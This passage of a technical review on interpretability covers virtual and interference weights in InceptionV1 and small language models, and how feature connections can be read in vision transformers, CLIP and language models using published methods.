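At any offset, a client's weight from the curve block varies with the curve's orientation, and that variation must be made of the same waves, though the analysis of InceptionV1 doesn't extend to the block's clients. In the toy circle detector, an arch in the top cell has a weight of +1 and a cup has −0.5, which are 0.25 plus and minus 0.75. An evolute detector swaps the signs of the 0.75 but keeps the 0.25. The wave that repeats twice per turn has the same value for an arch and a cup, so it can contribute only to the 0.25. The difference between a circle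 and an evolute must therefore come from the waves that repeat once or three times.

The evidence for blocks is good, but the test data favoured them. Fel and colleagues made artificial data by adding up points from circles, spheres and similar shapes, in line with the assumption behind their method. The method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. For curves in InceptionV1, a block seems the more natural description because orientation is continuous. It may be less suitable for features such as cars and dogs, which don't vary continuously from one to the other.

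Further up the network, Bozoukov's chain of animal features comes closest to a forward reading. He gives the formula for weights between features, but he found the links in that chain by ablation. According to Bozoukov, Gorton has also described a circuit between the last two layers, mixed5a and mixed5b, in a blog post.

### Virtual weights with no useful role

Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't make every virtual weight meaningful. Suppose a network has to store five features as arrows of length 1 in a two-dimensional space and then recover each one. The best it can do is space the arrows 72 degrees apart. Reading the first feature means multiplying by its own arrow, which gives the cosine of the angle to each of the others:

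| Feature present | Angle | Virtual weight to the first feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0° | 1 |
| its two neighbours | 72° | 0.31 |
| the other two | 144° | −0.81 |

Only the weight of 1 is useful. When just one feature is present, ReLU removes the effect of −0.81, and a bias of −0.31 removes the effect of 0.31. But both weights are still there, and −0.81 is nearly as large in magnitude as the useful weight. Virtual weights like these, which exist only because features share space, are called interference weights.

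Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network of this kind to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and reproduce them. Each feature was active 2 per cent of the time. The network computes

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

so its virtual weights are the entries of $W^{\top}W$. Of the 10,000 entries, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are useful. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy bore no relation to those in the other.

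In that experiment, size alone nearly separated the useful weights from the interfering ones. A second, harder design required the network to imitate a larger circuit with 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. The larger circuit's connections fell into eight blocks, with about a tenth of the possible weights in each block present, giving roughly 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. The useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

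To tell useful virtual weights from interference, the researchers removed the weights one at a time and measured the change in the network's error. A weight was useful if removing it raised the error, and interference if the error fell or stayed the same. This takes one test per pair of features, which is too many for a large network, so they compared the results with estimates that need less computation, such as the size of a weight, its average effect, and how often it has any effect. These estimates were better at keeping the most important weights than at finding every useful one. The researchers call this work preliminary and ask readers to have little confidence in it.

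One of their variations resembles the case of cars and dogs, with two sets of 100 features where features from different sets never occur together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a negative weight to a feature that is already absent does no harm. So a large negative virtual weight from "car" to "dog" wouldn't show that the network uses cars to rule out dogs, since it might be large just because the two rarely occur together.

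### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a network trained on real text. The model has one layer and about 2.9 million weights. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 4,096, and its parts pass information through a shared list of 256 numbers. To describe the middle of the model, they used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a block's output from its input. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights.

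The token "IN" is one of the clearest cases. Of its direct connections to the output, the one to "utions" has the largest virtual weight, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The correct continuation after "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE is "E", which has a smaller weight.

The researchers measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's error when they remove it, as in the toy model. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ to output $j$, this is

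$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to output $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. With invented numbers, take a source that is always active at 1. A weight of 3 to an output with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much. The large weight hardly matters because other connections have already made its output implausible.

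By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and the little effect it had was harmful. Ranking by effectiveness removed it from the top of the list and moved "E" up to second place. In each of the six groups of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. A weight's size was sometimes a good guide too. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to sensible outputs.

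Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the error, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01. Removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1 but left about 50 million weights, many more than the original model had. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, most of them very slightly. The researchers estimate that 2.43 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, which is still about 8 million weights. They suspect that a better set of features is needed, rather than a better way of filtering the weights.

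### What this means for reading a vision network

The cause of interference is also present in image models. In InceptionV1, a dictionary with eight features per mixed3b neuron would send 3,840 features through the 16 bottleneck channels of mixed4a's 5×5 branch, so many of the virtual weights would have to overlap. But no published study appears to have measured how many of an image classifier's virtual weights are interference.

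Effectiveness should be fairly easy to adapt, since it requires only the classifier's category probabilities and can be measured on any photographs. Measuring helpfulness also requires the correct category for each photograph. Turner and colleagues averaged over a billion tokens, each with a known next token, because a typical weight helps in some places and hurts in others. ImageNet has only 1.2 million training pictures, so small effects would be much harder to detect.

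Each virtual weight in a vision network is part of a spatial grid, which provides evidence that a language model doesn't. But interference can produce a tidy grid as well as noise. Suppose an arch feature connects to a circle detector with weights of +1 at the top of the window and −0.5 at the bottom. If a fur feature's decoder vector happens to contain 0.3 of the arch feature's, and the rest of it has no connection to the circle detector, then fur will have weights of +0.3 at the top and −0.15 at the bottom. This is the arch feature's grid at 0.3 times the strength, although fur has nothing to do with circles.

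A family of grids that turn with the preferred orientation is harder to produce by accident, because every member would need the right overlap, so chance interference is an unlikely explanation for the connections from curves to circles. This argument is weaker for divots, which also come in every orientation and could overlap with the matching curve features. If divots had rotating grids to a circle detector, one would have to test whether those connections ever change the detector's response to photographs that contain divots without longer curves.

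## Does the method work in vision transformers?

A neuron in InceptionV1's mixed3b sends its output to mixed4a, so its 512 grids of output weights include all its direct connections. In a vision transformer, a neuron can connect directly to neurons in every later layer, and how information moves between parts of an image depends on the image. Reading output weights is still possible, but it reveals less about how the network uses a feature.

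### A running sum that every later layer reads

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, a widely used version, cuts an image of 224×224 pixels into 196 patches and gives each a list of 768 numbers. It adds one more list, the class token, which gathers information for the final answer. Each of its 12 layers has two steps. An attention step copies information between patches, and then a block of neurons, called an MLP, processes each patch separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list $x_t$ of patch $t$ instead of replacing it:

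$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{attention}_t(x_1,\dots,x_T),\qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{MLP}(x_t)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Neuron $i$ adds its output weights, a list of 768 numbers $g_i$, to the stream in proportion to its activation. A later neuron $k$ has a list of input weights, $e_k$, of the same length. The direct connection between them at the same patch is the dot product $g_i\cdot e_k$, a virtual weight like those between dictionary features. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so a neuron in the third layer can connect directly to 9 × 3,072 = 27,648 neurons in later layers, 54 times as many as a mixed3b neuron can in mixed4a.

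Ranking these clients is harder than in InceptionV1 because each step applies layer normalisation before it reads the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the stream's values at a patch and divides by their standard deviation. The division doesn't change the sign of a connection, and it scales all inputs at that patch by the same factor, but the factor can differ between layers. Suppose a curve neuron fires at 2 and has a dot product of 0.6 with each of two clients, one in the next layer and one near the end of the network. If the standard deviation is 2 in the next layer and 6 near the end, the first client receives 0.6 and the second only 0.2. Comparing clients in different layers therefore requires typical standard deviations, which have to be measured on images.

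### Attention has no fixed grid

An attention head is a unit that copies information from some patches to others. If head $h$ gives patch $s$ a share $A_h(t,s)$ of the attention from patch $t$, then neuron $i$ at patch $s$ contributes the following to neuron $k$ at patch $t$, leaving out normalisation:

$$a_i(s)\;A_h(t,s)\;\big(g_i W_h e_k\big)$$

The matrix $W_h$ is fixed after training and determines what the head copies. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) splits connections in language models the same way, into an attention score that depends on the input and a factor that involves the head's fixed weights. If the fixed factor is 0.8 and a curve neuron fires at 2, the contribution is 0.8 when the head's attention score for the curve is 0.5, and 0.08 when the score is 0.05.

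A convolutional layer has separate weights for a curve above the centre and a curve below it, but the fixed factor of an attention head is the same for both. So to detect a circle, a transformer needs heads that attend in different directions, or features that encode position.

For heads that always look in the same direction, one could reconstruct an approximate grid from the average attention $\bar A_h(d)$ at each offset $d$:

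$$\bar V[d,i,k]=\sum_h \bar A_h(d)\,\big(g_i W_h e_k\big)$$

Suppose one head gives 0.7 of its attention to the patch above and another gives 0.7 to the patch below. If an arch neuron's fixed factors to a client are 1 through the first head and −0.5 through the second, the grid has 0.7 above and −0.35 below, the pattern expected of a circle detector. But for a head that attends to whatever resembles the current patch, the average would combine many different attention patterns and might not match the pattern for any actual image.

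Features also influence where the heads look. Each patch produces a query, which describes what it is looking for, and a key, which describes what it offers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate how well two dictionary features match in a language model by passing their decoder vectors through the next layer's query and key weights:

$$s_{ij}^{(h)}=\frac{(g_iQ_h)\cdot(g_jK_h)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

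Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key lists. The same calculation is possible in a vision transformer, but a patch's score alone doesn't determine how much attention it gets. The head exponentiates the scores for all patches and divides each result by the sum of the results. If 196 patches all have a score of 0, raising one to 2 increases its share of the attention from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. If that patch starts at 4 and the others stay at 0, raising it to 6 increases its share from 22 to 67 per cent.

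| Connection | Available from weights alone | Requires an image |
|---|---|---|
| to a later neuron at the same patch | sign and unscaled strength | normalisation, and whether the client is active |
| to a neuron at another patch | what each head copies | how much attention the head gives to each patch |
| to the attention pattern | how well two features match | competition from other patches |
| through neurons in between | expanded weights | which of those neurons are active |

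### Measuring connections on images

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures connections on individual images, using the attention and normalisation values for each image. The researchers studied three transformers: a ViT-B/16 trained to classify images, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each layer and labelled 200 dictionary features per layer, about 6,600 in total.

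In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 students without relevant expertise found the dictionary features in every layer easier to interpret than the networks' neurons. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in the early or late layers. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points. The researchers labeled features using whole images and also the patches that activated them most, because an early feature may fire at only one patch.

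For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the strength of the connection is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the score for the chosen category minus the average score for all categories, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. The middle factor is the nearest equivalent of an output weight, but it includes everything that attention and the MLP do between the two features in this image. With invented numbers, if $u$ fires at 3 with a median of 0, and the two derivatives are 0.5 and 0.4, the strength is 0.6. If $d$ has no influence on the category, the strength is zero however strongly $u$ excites $d$. The strength therefore measures how much $u$ contributes to a particular answer through $d$, rather than how $u$ is used in general. The same method can be used to study how the network builds a later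 feature, by replacing $m$ with that feature's activation.

To find a circuit, the researchers choose the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that connect most strongly to them, and repeat this until they reach the first layer. To read forward instead, one would use the same formula but hold $u$ fixed and rank every $d$ in the next layer, preferably over many images.

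The method adds up each connection over all pairs of patches, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster but discards the spatial arrangement. The totals therefore can't distinguish circuits like the circle detector and evolute detector in the toy circuits for InceptionV1, which had the same inputs with the same two weights and differed only in the positions.

The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by measuring how much of the category score remained when they kept only the selected features. They averaged the result over circuits of many sizes:

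| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| random dictionary features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| selected dictionary features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Part of the improvement came from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Without the correction, the selected features in the ViT scored 74.2 per cent. These scores don't show how much of the network's behaviour the published diagrams explain, because most of those diagrams keep only three features per layer.

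The researchers also reimplemented the automated search by Rajaram and colleagues, which scores earlier neurons by their effect on later ones rather than on the answer. Its circuits preserved only 56.3 per cent of the ViT's category score. But removing their features reduced the activations of later features in the circuit by 57.2 per cent on average, slightly more than the 54.5 per cent for the new method. The second comparison is more relevant to finding which later features use a given feature, and it gives no clear reason to prefer the new method.

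### Curves in a transformer and in InceptionV1

The ViT has curve detectors in its second layer. The researchers drew curves at many angles and found that each detector responds to a particular angle. Together, the detectors cover the full range of angles, much like the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

They then traced the inputs of a feature in the fourth layer that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in the first layer lead to a line detector in the second, which leads to a curve detector in the third. Curve and line detectors together lead to the fourth-layer feature. DINOv2 and CLIP also build curve detectors from lines at different angles. The sequence resembles InceptionV1's, where edges lead to lines, then small curves, then full curves.

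The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' claim that the two circuits are mechanistically similar, because a transformer could use the same intermediate features as InceptionV1 and still combine them differently. InceptionV1's weights show which features contribute to the full detector, where each early curve has to be, and which orientations inhibit the detector. The transformer's circuit diagram shows which features contribute, but not from where, and the automated search that produced it, like earlier ones, tends to leave out inhibition.

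A feature in the ViT's first layer responds to L-shaped corners only if they are well aligned with the patch grid, and not if they are split across several patches. InceptionV1's first layer uses overlapping windows, so a corner that straddles two windows usually falls inside a third. Early detectors in a transformer may therefore miss a short curve if the patch grid splits it.

Transformers also have position detectors. Those in early layers respond to particular rows, columns or patches regardless of what the image shows, while those in later layers cover broader areas. In one circuit, early position detectors combine into broader ones and help activate a feature for the left side of an object. Position detectors can provide some of the spatial information that a convolutional network stores in the offsets of its weights.

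The curve circuit ends at a curve detector, so it doesn't show how later layers use curves. Circuits for whole objects give a few clues. In a photograph of a street sign, the ViT's features progress from stripes and diagonal lines to curves in the third layer, and then to letters and numbers. In CLIP's circuit for a tennis ball, features for the ball's sides and lower edge lead to a feature for a round object, and later to one for a ball. This is the closest published counterpart to InceptionV1's route from curves to circles, but it comes from a single image, and the researchers didn't test whether the round-object feature still fires without its edge inputs.

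### Copies that look like clients

For a Granny Smith apple, the ViT's circuit contains features for green in the first six layers, for round shapes from the seventh layer on, and then for round fruits. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in the tenth layer and remains through the last layer.

Much of this continuity comes from the residual stream. Once a layer has added a "green" pattern to the stream, the pattern remains there unless a later layer cancels it, and each layer's autoencoder may learn its own feature for it. Two green features in successive layers can then have a strong connection even if no neuron or attention head between them uses green. A forward reading that took only the strongest connection would often mistake a copy of the feature for its main downstream use.

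The researchers compared decoder vectors to check whether features were copies of earlier ones. A similarity close to 1 with a single earlier feature would suggest a copy. For every pair of successive layers in the apple circuit, the next-layer feature most similar to an earlier one was also in the circuit. The strongest connections also led to the most similar features, except at three points. At one of them, two features in the fourth layer had similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to a feature in the fifth, but their combined vector had a similarity of 0.62. The researchers take this as a sign that the network combines the two features.

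Ablation gives better evidence that the network uses a feature. In the ViT's circuit for freight cars, features for graffiti, containers and wheels lead to the freight-car feature. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. The researchers removed one misleading feature of this kind for each of seven categories and tested how well the network distinguished images containing only the misleading object from images of the real category. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. The network had therefore been using these features as evidence for the wrong objects, although the test doesn't show which connections carried that evidence.

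### Second-order effects in CLIP

CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, where a high dot product between an image and a caption means they match. Its vision transformer computes an image's position in that space from the class token. A neuron that fires at an image patch can therefore affect the output only after attention carries its activity to the class token.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the second-order effects of neurons in CLIP*, describe neurons by this route, from the neuron through later attention layers to the output. Leaving out normalisation, the effect of neuron $i$ on the match with a caption $c$ is

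$$\sum_h\sum_s a_i(s)\,A_h(\text{class},s)\,\big(g_iW_hP\big)\cdot c$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads in all later layers, and $P$ maps the class token into the shared space. Suppose a neuron fires at only one patch, with an activation of 3. One head gives that patch 0.2 of its attention and has a fixed factor of 0.5 for the caption "a ship", so it adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Another head gives the patch 0.1 of its attention and has a factor of −0.4, so it subtracts 3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.12. The neuron's total second-order effect on "a ship" is 0.18.

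The fixed factors come from the weights and the caption, and only the activations and attention require an image. Because the result lies in the same space as captions, researchers can use it to describe the neuron in words. But the method leaves out effects that pass through later MLP neurons. If a curve neuron excites a circle neuron, which helps the network recognise a plate, the second-order effect does not include that chain. The method is therefore better for describing neurons that already represent something a caption might mention than for finding what a curve detector helps to build.

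### Reading features by their outputs in language models

Researchers have tested descriptions based on output weights most thoroughly in language models, whose outputs are tokens that a person can read. Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the final layer's weights gives every token a score, showing which words the feature directly makes more or less likely.

Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens resemble each other in spelling and meaning and the scores concentrate on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were semantic. They then removed semantic features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a non-semantic feature that had a similar output strength and fired at the same place. Removing the semantic feature typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending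 on the layer, compared with about 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature.

In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features were semantic when judged by the input tokens they recognise, but almost none were when judged by their outputs. An early feature can be important to the network without pointing towards any particular word. The researchers' query and key scores show some of these other uses, but only in the next layer. The researchers also compute these scores for each feature in isolation, whereas in the running network the whole residual stream determines the normalisation and the features present compete for attention.

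Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed WeightLens, which describes the features of transcoders. It finds the tokens that match a feature's encoder vector, adds tokens from earlier features that have unusually strong connections to it, and keeps only those that activate the feature when the model processes them. It can also list tokens that the feature promotes, but has no comparable check for these. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. It works only with transcoders and can't properly describe features that depend on context.

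ROTATE, by Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separates the meanings of a polysemantic neuron without running the model on any text. It searches near the neuron's weight vector $w$ for a direction $v$ that strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, by minimising

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(vU)\big)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

$U$ converts the direction $v$ into token scores. Kurtosis, written Kurt, is high when a few scores are far from the rest. The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original weights. After finding one direction, the method masks its main tokens and searches again to find a different meaning. Removing one direction from a neuron's output weights made that direction's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in text decoded from those weights, while removing a different direction made them 14 to 24 per cent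 more frequent. The main tests covered 100 neurons in each of two layers per model, and the method worked best in middle and late layers.

In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, so its activation can be strongly negative. A positive output weight then has an inhibitory effect. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards "again". From its weights, Gerstner and Schütze expected mostly positive activations, but in 67.7 per cent of cases the two readings had opposite signs, making the activation negative. Anyone reading output weights in a vision transformer with neurons of this type would also have to check the sign of the activations.

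### What can replace the vocabulary?

Some steps in these methods transfer directly to vision, while others depend on having a list of readable tokens:

| Step | Needs a vocabulary? | Equivalent in a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| connect one feature to another | no | the same dot product |
| calculate how features affect attention | no | the same query and key weights |
| name a feature by what it promotes | yes | categories in a classifier, captions in CLIP |
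| name a feature by the inputs it recognises | yes | pixel patterns and positions |
| split a neuron with ROTATE | yes | scores for categories or a list of captions |

For the input side, a reader can use the first step of the transformer, which turns a patch of pixels $p_t$ into a list of numbers and adds a vector $r_t$ for its position:

$$x_t = Ep_t + r_t$$

Multiplying an early neuron's input weights by $E$ gives a small coloured picture of the patch that would activate it most. Multiplying them by each $r_t$ gives a map of the positions that activate it most. This should work best in the first layer, before attention has mixed the patches.

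An ImageNet classifier's only outputs are object categories, and none of them is for curves. The residual replacement study used category scores to help label features, and found them especially informative for late features. DINOv2 has neither categories nor captions, so a researcher would need to train a classifier on top of it. CLIP can compare a feature with any caption, but a researcher has to choose the list of captions, and according to the same study, such lists miss subtle concepts that CLIP can't represent well.

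A curve detector's highest-scoring categories might be plates, clocks and wheels. This would suggest that curves help the network recognise round things, but it wouldn't show whether the network first assembles the curves into a circle. To find that step, a researcher would have to follow the dot products and attention heads to later features and check whether any respond to circles.
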